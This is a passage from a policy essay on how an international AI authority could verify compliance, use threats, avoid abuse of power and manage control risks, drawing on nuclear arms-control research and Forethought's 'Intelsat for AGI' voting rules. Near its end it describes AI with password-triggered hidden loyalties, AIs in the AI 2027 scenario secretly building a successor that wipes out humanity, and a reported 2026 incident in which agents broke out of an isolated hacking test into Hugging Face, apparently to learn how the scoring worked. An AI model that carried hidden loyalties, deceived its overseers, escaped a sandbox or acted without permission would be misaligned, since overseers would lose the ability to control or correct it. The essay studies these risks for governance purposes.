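The bottom row has no close equivalent in nuclear inspection. Inspecting a reactor doesn't give the inspector a reactor, but a state that gave the authority full access to its best weights would be handing them over to the body that was trying to stay ahead of it. Inspectors could instead test the model on the owner's computers and leave without a copy. But they would still learn its capabilities and weaknesses, and they would have to trust the owner to show them the right model.

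Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look nearly identical, and telling them apart would require access to code and training data that no government could safely give. They reject the comparison with the IAEA because an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's military forces. Their argument is strong against a treaty that bans military uses of AI, but weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, which inspectors might check mostly from the second and third rows of the table.

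Even those records could reveal more over time. As Daley points out, a government has to consider what future AI might infer from the data it hands over today.

Opponents of an agreement could also use any remaining doubt against it. During the test-ban talks, scientists knew that a country might muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. According to Daley, opponents of a ban could assume that it was easy and demand inspections strict enough to rule it out. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to the possibility of a training run spread across many small sites, and ruling that out might require more access than any state would grant.

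### Do nuclear threats work?

If states won't join willingly, an authority might use its lead to threaten them. No one has tried this with AI, but political scientists have studied how often nuclear-armed states get their way.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, at least one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so the records contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

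| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear challengers and all others | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target and all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers, adjusted | 29% | 41% |
| Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers facing non-nuclear targets, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that accounts for differences such as conventional military strength and the stakes. The gap between 29% and 41% is too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but it provides no evidence that they help. The conclusion stayed the same when Sechser and Fuhrmann compared arsenal sizes, and when they also counted partial compliance and threats that involved limited fighting.

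They attribute the result to the limits of nuclear weapons. A bomb can destroy a city but can't capture it or rescue a hostage, and a state that used one would face enormous international consequences. The state making the threat seldom has its own survival at risk, so the target has good reason to doubt that it would use the bomb. In 1968 American threats failed to make North Korea release the USS *Pueblo*, although North Korea had no nuclear weapons and would have lost little by letting the ship go.

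Kroenig (2013), by contrast, argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of war in a crisis and is more likely to win. His data came from the long-established International Crisis Behavior project and covered 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a later paper on the same research, counts 26 disputes, presumably because Kroenig looked at each from both sides. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, Kroenig found that the superior side was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

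The two camps also attacked each other's data. Kroenig criticised *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), an earlier article that used the same compellent-threat records. He called some of the results "bizarre" because, where they showed any effect of military strength, weaker states seemed to do better. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Standoffs* that about 85% of the crises in the catalogue Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. Studies based on that catalogue may count the 1991 Gulf War as a success because the United States won, even though the American threat had failed when Iraq rejected the ultimatum.

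The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Kroenig asked which of two nuclear-armed states tends to come out ahead in a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear-armed states get more from explicit demands than other states do. A larger arsenal could help with one and not the other. But very few of these cases involved a threat to use nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and put the success rate at 30%. With so few cases, judging success differently in one or two of them would change the rate a good deal.

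Downes and Glaser think both camps pay too little attention to how states enter a crisis. A government that expects to lose will often give way before anyone makes a threat, so the governments still resisting when a threat is made tend to be determined. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* applies similar reasoning to unequal arsenals. It finds a statistical association between superiority and victory when two arsenals are similar in size, but no advantage when they are very different. A much weaker state that still resists probably thinks giving in would threaten its existence. An authority with an overwhelming lead might therefore find that most states comply without a threat and that the few that refuse are almost impossible to frighten.

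The argument continues because governments still buy weapons based on it. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent and accuses its supporters of using historical evidence selectively. On balance, the record gives an authority little reason to expect that a large lead alone would make a determined state obey.

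### What carries over to AI

These studies are about making a state change what it is already doing, which researchers generally find harder than deterring it from starting. They are most relevant to an authority demanding that a non-member join or that a violator shut down a training run in progress. An authority warning members not to start a forbidden run might succeed more often than the rates above suggest.

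Threats that rely on AI could also avoid some of the weaknesses of nuclear threats. An authority could cut off a country's access to its models, or disrupt a single data centre, without killing thousands of people. The target would find such a threat easier to believe because the authority would have less to lose by carrying it out. If the authority could stop a violator's training run, it could also keep the violator from getting what it wanted, which nuclear weapons can rarely do.

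A violator has to believe that the authority can carry out its threat. By August 1945 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do, but the authority's best methods of attack would be secret. If it demonstrated one, the target could repair the weakness, but if it didn't, a stubborn government might assume it was bluffing. Downes and Glaser found that a large nuclear advantage is more likely to help when the threat comes as a surprise, as the American bombs did to Japan in 1945. An authority created to enforce a public treaty would seldom have the advantage of surprise, because states would have known about its lead when they decided whether to resist.

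Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks it would still give its owner only limited power over nuclear-armed states. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet American superiority has not made it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could guarantee a successful disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Thousands of parts and people would have to work correctly the first time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or hide weapons in the sea.

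If Fearon is right, an AI lead could keep making the authority richer and better informed without giving it much more leverage over Russia or China. He argues that confrontations between nuclear powers resemble auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win against a stronger opponent. This matters for enforcement because a government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future may care as much about a training run as about an invasion.

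Fearon's argument is about conquest and coercion on vital matters, but an authority might only want to damage some computers. It is uncertain whether a government would risk nuclear war over that, and the government itself might not know. Fearon also accepts that AI able to control or blackmail a country's leaders would defeat the defences he describes, and that a one-sided advantage in hacking could temporarily make conventional forces much more powerful. His case is most convincing for AI that still depends on factories, armies and untested equipment.

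### What might persuade states to join

Threats would work least well against the most powerful states, so an authority would need to make those states want to join. Forethought's plan offers access to models and a share of the profits. Mueller warns that rewards have credibility problems too, and work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well. That arrangement helps the authority trust the state, but does much less to help the state trust the authority, which could stop the rewards once its lead was secure. A state might feel safer with something it could keep, such as chips on its own soil, but those chips would also make it easier to leave the agreement and start racing.

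The authority's promises to respect members' sovereignty have a similar weakness. Mueller notes that a country can reassure its rivals by remaining open to punishment, if they believe they could hurt it badly enough. Nuclear-armed members could rely partly on their own weapons to hold the authority to its word, so they would risk the least by joining but would also be the hardest to control. Members without nuclear weapons would depend on the authority's internal safeguards, and some might decide they needed their own nuclear weapons.

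States may find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a race for a prize worth 100, and racing wastes 10, so the winner gets 90 and the loser gets nothing. Each expects 45 from racing, so both would prefer an agreement that gives them 50 each. If one state then learns that it has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 72 from racing and will no longer accept 50. The weaker state now expects only 18, so both would still gain by splitting the 100 into 75 and 25, but the weaker state would have to trust a much stronger partner to keep giving it its share.

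Daley similarly thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last, and that a country with a decisive lead would have little reason to take part. The Soviet Union refused in 1946, when only one side had the weapon, so an AI agreement might be more likely while the leading countries are still closely matched. But governments that act early have less proof that the danger is real, and a crisis that convinced them might come just as one country gains a large lead.

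Political uncertainty could also create an opening for an agreement. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of a book by Vaynman, describes her finding that changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Such an opening could come at any stage of AI development, and nobody could plan a treaty around it.

Some states may join because the alternative looks worse. Most countries have no chance of leading in AI, so without an authority they would depend on whichever country or company led. Even a small vote in a joint body could be better than that. China's choice would depend more on how the body was set up. It would have reason to prefer a body in which it had real power to an unrestrained American lead, but a body that excluded it and gave the United States most of the votes would be hard to distinguish from that lead. The United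 States would have the least to gain from joining while it was ahead, unless its leaders came to fear losing control of the technology themselves.

Fearon suggests that states share a narrower interest in keeping AI from helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because both would lose from it, and the leading AI states might cooperate on AI for the same reason. An authority that began with this danger would threaten the great powers less. Monitoring would still be difficult because much of the research that could help someone make such a weapon also has great medical value.

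### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting such an authority. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The Chinese statement called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not require either country to limit its training runs. Days after the announcement, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never "stifle" AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

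China had supported international rules more openly. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a global plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) regard this as an attempt to write the rules to China's advantage. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the article's section on the current state of AI, and Dodge and Hochberg then edited it.

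Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, citing Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the poor Soviet record on arms control. They argue that American companies would obey because their courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, an agreement would also give China time to catch up, since it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They consider verification close to impossible for AI, and want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can while denying China chips, software and expertise.

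China may well cheat if it thinks it can get away with it, and a treaty that relied on Chinese goodwill would be a poor one. Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that a state will cheat whenever it gains by doing so, and the outcome depends on whether inspectors could catch the cheating in time without learning too much. Dodge and Hochberg are more pessimistic about this than Daley, who thinks a large training run uses enough chips and power to leave evidence before it is finished. Some of the Soviet record also fits Daley's view. The Soviet biological weapons programme broke a treaty that had no inspectors, so it is weak evidence of how Moscow would have behaved under strict inspection.

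Because China is behind in AI, it would want limits on the United States whether it meant to comply or cheat, so its support for an agreement doesn't show which it intends. Other governments also can't count on American law to keep the United States in an agreement. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Beijing would have to consider whether a future president might leave an AI agreement with the American lead intact.

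If the two governments wanted to do more than discuss incidents, they could start by testing monitoring methods together. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The scientists were able to begin before politicians had agreed on a ban. But they worked within an established arms control system, and Daley doubts that there will be twenty years to do the same for AI.

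## What would stop the authority from abusing its power?

A government might approve of how the authority treats violators and still fear that it would use its power for other purposes. William MacAskill, whose "Intelsat for AGI" plan would create such a body, shares that fear. In a Forethought note on world government, he and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world without anyone planning it.

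### From AI project to world government

The argument starts with the AI's instructions. Developers train a model to follow a document, often called a constitution or model spec, that sets out how it should behave and whom it should obey. Somebody has to write this document, interpret it where it is unclear, and change it when necessary. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI does as it is told, the board then controls every copy of it and the later systems those copies help to build.

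Next, the AI speeds up AI research so much that the project has superintelligence before anyone else can catch up. This gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. It could automate nearly the whole economy, overpower any army and take control of resources in space. Other governments would keep only the powers the project let them keep. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to.

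All of this requires the AI to obey the board, because otherwise the AI itself would hold the power, which is a different danger. It also requires progress to be fast, to continue until AI is far beyond human ability, and to happen inside the project without much help from outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but say only that present evidence can't rule out the extreme version. The project's lead in AI must also give it control over states that can still fight back. If Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power are justified, the project might dominate most countries without governing Russia or China.

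If any of these steps fails, the authority may only be a rich and influential agency. AI research could slow down for lack of chips or electricity, and competitors could catch up. Other countries could also act early by threatening war or refusing to sell parts for chip-making machines until the project shared its weights.

But such threats would work less well against a joint authority than against one country. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a coalition would have more military power, might contain the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. So the qualities that would make an authority good at enforcement also remove most outside checks on it.

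MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a joint government project because company boards weren't designed to handle political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or just ignore it. If several governments share control and one turns authoritarian, the others can resist it. In their example, each national leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to cooperate to do it. The chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

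This makes joint control look safer than it is. It assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but several democracies could turn authoritarian at the same time for the same reasons, and a powerful leader could pressure the others. It also depends on how many governments have to agree, which under Intelsat for AGI is often only one.

### A world with no outside

This kind of outcome is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control major features of its territory, including taxes and borders. It could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.

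An authority that could reliably stop every rival AI project would already have much of the power to prevent threats, even if its treaty allowed it only to stop those projects. The founders of a well-behaved authority would want roughly what Bostrom imagines, a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice because it would enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave them alone.

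Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that a good one could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states can't. But a bad singleton would have no rivals, and nobody could leave it. When a state today ruins its economy or oppresses its people, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Without those pressures, and with good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last forever.

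### Who might abuse the lead

The authority as a whole could abuse its power over countries outside it. Its members might follow the voting rules and still demand cheap minerals from a non-member, or declare a trade rival no longer in good standing. Rules that protect members from one another would not prevent this, because the members would agree.

The strongest member could also take control of the authority. Forethought worries that the United States might seize the data centres once the project has built AGI. The United States could also act less openly, using its votes, money and staff to influence the authority until it did whatever the US government wanted.

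A small group inside the authority could also take power from all the governments, including its own. The plotters might be senior officials, executives of the company that builds the AI, or a few engineers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied this danger, which they call an AI-enabled coup. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI that leaders have openly made loyal to themselves, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most dangerous capabilities.

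Sole access is part of the authority's design. Precautions against spies, such as MAGIC's separate groups of scientists, may also make a coup easier, because fewer people could notice a plot.

### Counting the votes

Intelsat for AGI has the most detailed rules of any such proposal. Equity would determine votes. Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, reserving 10% for countries in good standing, and selling the remaining 23% to later members and companies.

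Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, because all the others together have only 48% of the vote. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the plan and the notes around it, explains that this is deliberate. Other countries would have real influence over a few decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. This should make the plan easier for the United States to accept and keep the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy.

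A lot therefore depends on what counts as a major decision. The list in Forethought's draft treaty includes limits on the model spec, the choice of company to build the AI, the release of model weights, changes to the treaty, and enforcement. It doesn't include changes to the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold or permission to train above it. Read literally, the draft would let the United States, with only its own votes, change the threshold for everyone or approve a training run above it by an American company that accepted the project's checks.

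Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The United States and the eight other founders together have 67%, just over the required 66.7%. If no other country votes with them, the United States needs all eight, and any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes can block the decision. The other members cannot reach two thirds without the United States, so the authority could not punish it.

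These figures assume that every share counts towards the total. But companies that buy equity get no vote, and the 10% reserve may carry no vote for non-members either, because Forethought lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. If the project counts only voting shares, the American portion grows.

| Shares that carry a vote | Total | American portion | Extra points the United States needs for two thirds |
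|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% on sale, if companies buy it all | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States can pass major decisions alone once 22% of the equity carries no vote. If the 10% held in reserve counts toward that, companies, whose shares carry no vote, need to buy only another 12% out of the 23% on sale. Forethought proposes selling these shares in stages, so if unsold shares carry no vote either, the United States could start out with two thirds of the votes. It could then rewrite the treaty or punish any country it chose.

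The main text of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be a mistake, since MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but it could determine whether the United States needs anyone else's consent.

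The satellite consortium that inspired the plan had a stronger voting rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European countries had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. A rule like this would suit an AI authority better than a plain two-thirds majority, because it requires votes from other countries however large the American share becomes.

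Scher and colleagues go further and give every member of their executive council a veto over the decisions of the technical body that applies the treaty. No single country could then use that body against the rest of the council. But a council member caught cheating could veto the response. Baruch raised the same objection to letting the Security Council decide punishments for atomic violations. Giving fewer members the power to block decisions makes it easier to enforce the treaty against a powerful member, but also makes it easier for a majority to abuse the authority.

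### Keys, switches and data centres

In addition to voting, Forethought's plan would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that only two thirds of the founders acting together could unlock them. Each founder would count equally for this purpose, however much equity it held. Any six founders could unlock a stored model, so the United States would need five others, and six others could do it without the United States. If the United States left, its former partners might still have the model and half of the computers.

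But a model has to be unlocked before anyone can use it. An authority that used its AI continuously to look for secret training runs would have working copies on thousands of chips, half of them in the United States. A government that seized the buildings that house those chips might get a working copy, unless the chips could keep the weights encrypted while computing. A new model also exists whole in the data centre that trained it before anyone can divide it up. Forethought proposes the scheme only if it proves technically feasible.

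If American troops entered a data centre to seize it, another founder's government could use a kill switch to shut it down. Forethought leaves open whether one leader could do this alone. If so, a single nervous or blackmailed prime minister could halt enforcement everywhere. If several leaders had to act together, the troops might copy the model before the leaders agreed to act. The troops might also disconnect the switch. And most of the other founders rely on American military protection, so their leaders might hesitate to use it.

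Spreading the data centres among the founders follows the same logic as the "strategic balance" of atomic plants in 1946, but here the United States would have half the computing power. If the rest were divided evenly among the other eight founders, each would have 6.25% of the total, an eighth of the American share. By the catch-up formula used earlier for outsiders, an eightfold advantage in compute gives a lead of 1.2 to 1.9 years. The eight could match the United States by pooling their computers, but only if they stayed united while Washington offered some of them a separate deal.

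Superintelligence would weaken all these physical safeguards. Whoever controlled it could use it to find a flaw in the encryption, talk a leader out of pressing the switch, or hide a copy of the model before anyone noticed. The switches would be most useful early on, when shutting down a data centre would still stop the project. But the founders would also have the least proof then that anything was wrong, so they might have to act on suspicion.

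### Orders that the AI should refuse

Forethought's draft suggests that the model spec should keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This could be the best protection against a small group of plotters. If the AI refuses to help them, they have to persuade thousands of people instead. This rule might work better as AI improves, since a more capable model might recognise that an innocent-looking request was part of a plot.

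A rule trained into the authority's AI works only if the training succeeds. An engineer at the company that builds and trains the AI could secretly make it loyal to an employer or a government. Members could send their own experts to test the model, but it might reveal a hidden loyalty only in response to a password that no tester knows. The authority could reduce this risk by letting engineers from several countries check the training data and every change to the code. But that would make the authority's secrets harder to keep, and anyone who stole the model could try to train the rule out of their copy.

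Protecting non-members is harder. If the AI obeys any decision that gets two thirds of the votes, it will help the members bully an outsider whenever they vote to. The members could write Forethought's promise about sovereignty into the model spec, but they could then vote to declare a country out of good standing or to change the spec. If the AI could refuse to carry out even a properly passed decision, it would become an unelected political power. The founders might require a unanimous vote to change a few rules, but the members might then be unable to correct a mistake in those rules.

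### A temporary arrangement

MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to be temporary because designing a world government is very hard. They think people would do it better with more time and help from advanced AI.

The satellite consortium is an encouraging precedent. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought them into force in 1973. The American share of the vote was over 50% before the change and was capped at 40% afterwards. COMSAT, the private American company that had managed the system, also lost that role after a transition period that ended in 1979.

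The United States gave up this power partly because everyone had expected its lead in satellites to shrink. As Forethought explains, European governments accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be in a stronger position later. The United States cared most about the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use, and was willing to trade later influence for control over them.

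An AI authority's lead might grow instead. An intelligence explosion could be over well before the draft treaty's five-year deadline for permanent arrangements. By then, a country that had gained control of the project would have little reason to give anything up. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the trade if its dominance is increasing. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

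The draft has a deadline but no rule for what happens if the members miss it. Since changes to the treaty need two thirds of the votes, the United States could block every replacement and carry on under the old terms. A stronger version would let the authority's powers lapse unless the other founders renewed them, for instance by unlocking the model again each year. That might work for as long as those founders could still switch the project off.

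### When the overseers can't follow the work

Even honest officials need oversight. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen to ordinary political checks if a superintelligent AI had a limited public job, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. An authority run by people would have a similar problem if it depended on AI that its member governments couldn't evaluate.

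Rost compares the authority with a central bank. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor, and choose a successor. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability between the authority and its overseers would make all the checks fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work for themselves.

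Suppose the authority reports a secret training run in a non-member state and asks its members for permission to disable the data centre. The members can ask for the evidence, but it is a faint pattern in millions of electricity and shipping records that only the authority's AI can interpret. They can also dismiss the director, but they won't know whether the next one is more honest.

The authority's powers could also grow without a coup. Rost expects governments to hand a capable body more tasks because it does the first ones well, and to forgive it for exceeding its powers in an emergency. A body that polices AI might take on computer crime, then bank fraud, then the security of elections, and each step could be lawful and sensible. The Roman Republic limited its emergency dictators to six months. Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned within sixteen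 days. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and they could punish him for staying on.

Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow their rulers' reasoning, so an AI that nobody can understand seems bound to fail them. He replies that the tests aren't rigged against AI, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. This only partly answers the objection, since he defines his AI as far beyond any human institution, and a real authority might not be. Member governments could narrow the gap between themselves and the authority by using its own models to check its work. They would also want some models from separate teams, since copies of one model might share an error or hidden loyalty.

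Rost similarly suggests having several AI systems check one another, and limiting the job to areas where people can judge the results. People can judge the results of some enforcement. If the authority disables a data centre, inspectors can visit afterwards and check whether it held thousands of undeclared chips. But if a threat makes a government back down in private, there is much less to inspect.

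### A club of democracies or a body for everyone

MacAskill and Hadshar would give control to a coalition of democracies. They argue that the United States would never accept a global democracy in which it had to give up so much power, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one. They also argue that a wider body would add little to the range of moral views in charge. Moving from one dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. They add that worldwide voting might make authoritarian rule more likely, citing a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries.

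The survey is weak support, because governments don't vote as their citizens answer questionnaires, and 31% is not reassuring. The argument about numbers also doesn't address the main complaint, which is that the coalition could shut down the computers of countries whose people have no vote in it. A Nigerian who objects to that may not care how varied the coalition's moral views are. The division between democracies and dictatorships doesn't explain who is left out either, since India, Brazil and France are not among the founders and would have to buy their way in. In his plan for the project, MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI.

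A universal body would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies, and by including China it might reduce the danger of a race. It would also give countries left out of the coalition some protection against abuse by its members, which none of the votes, keys and switches in Intelsat for AGI do. But it would give dictatorships a say over a technology that could help them control their own people, and the great powers could block its decisions, as they often do in the Security Council. A coalition of democracies could also fall under a dictatorship, because if one country has 52% of the votes, control of the coalition depends heavily on that country's elections.

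Nobody has found a good way to count votes in a universal body. MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that if each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Giving each person one vote would let a government gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance, but they admit that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

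An AI authority could let a few countries run the model but require a wider assembly to approve any attack on a non-member. The satellite consortium's permanent agreements separated powers in a similar way. Forethought describes an assembly in which each country had one vote, a second body with weighted votes, and a smaller board that handled daily management. An AI authority's assembly might need weeks to decide, which would matter little for a trade ban but a great deal if a forbidden training run were a month from finishing.

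## Could staying ahead cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent?

Even if every government in the authority is honest, the authority could cause a disaster by accident. States sign the agreement because they think more powerful AI is dangerous, but the agreement may then require the authority to keep building it. If the authority stops, others catch up, perhaps within a year or so, but continuing runs the risk its members wanted to avoid.

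The risk also accumulates. Suppose the authority needs a new generation of AI every year to stay ahead, and has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of each one. Over ten years, the chance of losing control at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In any single year, the authority might still judge a 2% risk to be better than letting a violator take the lead.

### Why a decisive lead may be the hardest to control

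In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman criticise the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require two things. AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because otherwise rivals could keep pace through their own projects or attack the leader's data centres in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that no country could credibly threaten to retaliate.

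Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, meaning that they could no longer meaningfully constrain what it did. But they argue that if superintelligence could defeat every army, as the racers assume, losing control would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the AI could also defeat its owner's army. It would be more likely because a sudden leap in capabilities leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that work on one model may fail on a far more powerful one. A race adds to the danger by giving developers a reason to move resources from safety to capabilities.

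Losing control of its AI would be no less severe for an authority than for anyone else, because an AI that could overpower any violator could also overpower the authority. An AI with a smaller lead, enough to disrupt a data centre but not to disarm a country, would be less dangerous if the authority lost control of it, but also less useful against a great power.

The authority's risk of losing control depends more on how it got its lead. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could gain a decisive advantage gradually, because rivals would see it coming and intervene, and the benefits of AI would spread across borders. A working agreement could change both conditions, because members would have accepted that the authority should be ahead, and chip restrictions would slow everyone else. The authority could then gain a large lead while improving its own AI slowly.

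Their argument is therefore most worrying for an authority that governments create in the middle of a race and that needs an intelligence explosion to get ahead. It is weaker against an authority that starts early and includes nearly every country with strong AI.

### When could the authority afford to pause?

A single project with a long lead could stop whenever its AI looked dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sees this as an important advantage of putting all AGI development under the US government. A company that pauses today may lose customers to a less careful one. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one standard for when to stop, and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring it.

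A national project would still have foreign competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that if the project's safety tests were inconclusive, it might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of falling behind. A joint authority would have less reason for that fear if those competitors were members.

The authority can pause and still keep its lead only if it can solve the safety problem before others catch up. Under the catch-up assumptions used earlier, even a hundredfold advantage in compute would allow a pause of only 2.6 to 4.2 years. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be impossible to show that very advanced models are safe before developers can train them. If so, pauses will probably be necessary, and nobody knows how long they would last.

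The worst time for the authority to discover a breach would be while it has paused its own training because it can't show that its next model is safe. If it then learned that a country was secretly training a similar model, it could resume its own training, let the country finish, or try to stop the country with the AI it already has.

Katzke and Futerman describe a government that believes building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that a rival will build it first, which the government considers just as bad. If it were concerned mainly with its own survival, it would go ahead. An enforcing body with the same beliefs might too, and its estimate of a rival's secret programme could be wrong. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress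 had made their work less cautious. She suggests separating the people who track rivals from the people who build the AI, since the builders have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

### AI as the enforcer

An authority with a large lead would probably use its AI for more than research. The AI could examine evidence, recommend penalties and carry out cyber attacks, all faster than people could. Governments that distrust each other's officials might even prefer to give these jobs to an AI.

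*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, describes how this could go wrong. In one of its endings, the United States and China agree to replace their rival superintelligences with a single AI called Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace. The two governments let their existing AIs design it, but neither AI is loyal to its government. They build Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals, and it eventually wipes out humanity. The story illustrates a problem with verification, because each government could check that the other had installed the agreed AI but could not tell what that AI would do. It is not evidence that this would happen.

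An enforcement AI could also cause harm without any secret goal. It might try too hard to do its job and attack something without permission, as AI systems did several times in 2026.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent is an AI system that works on a task by itself over many steps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI hacking test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the attack was mainly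 an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked.

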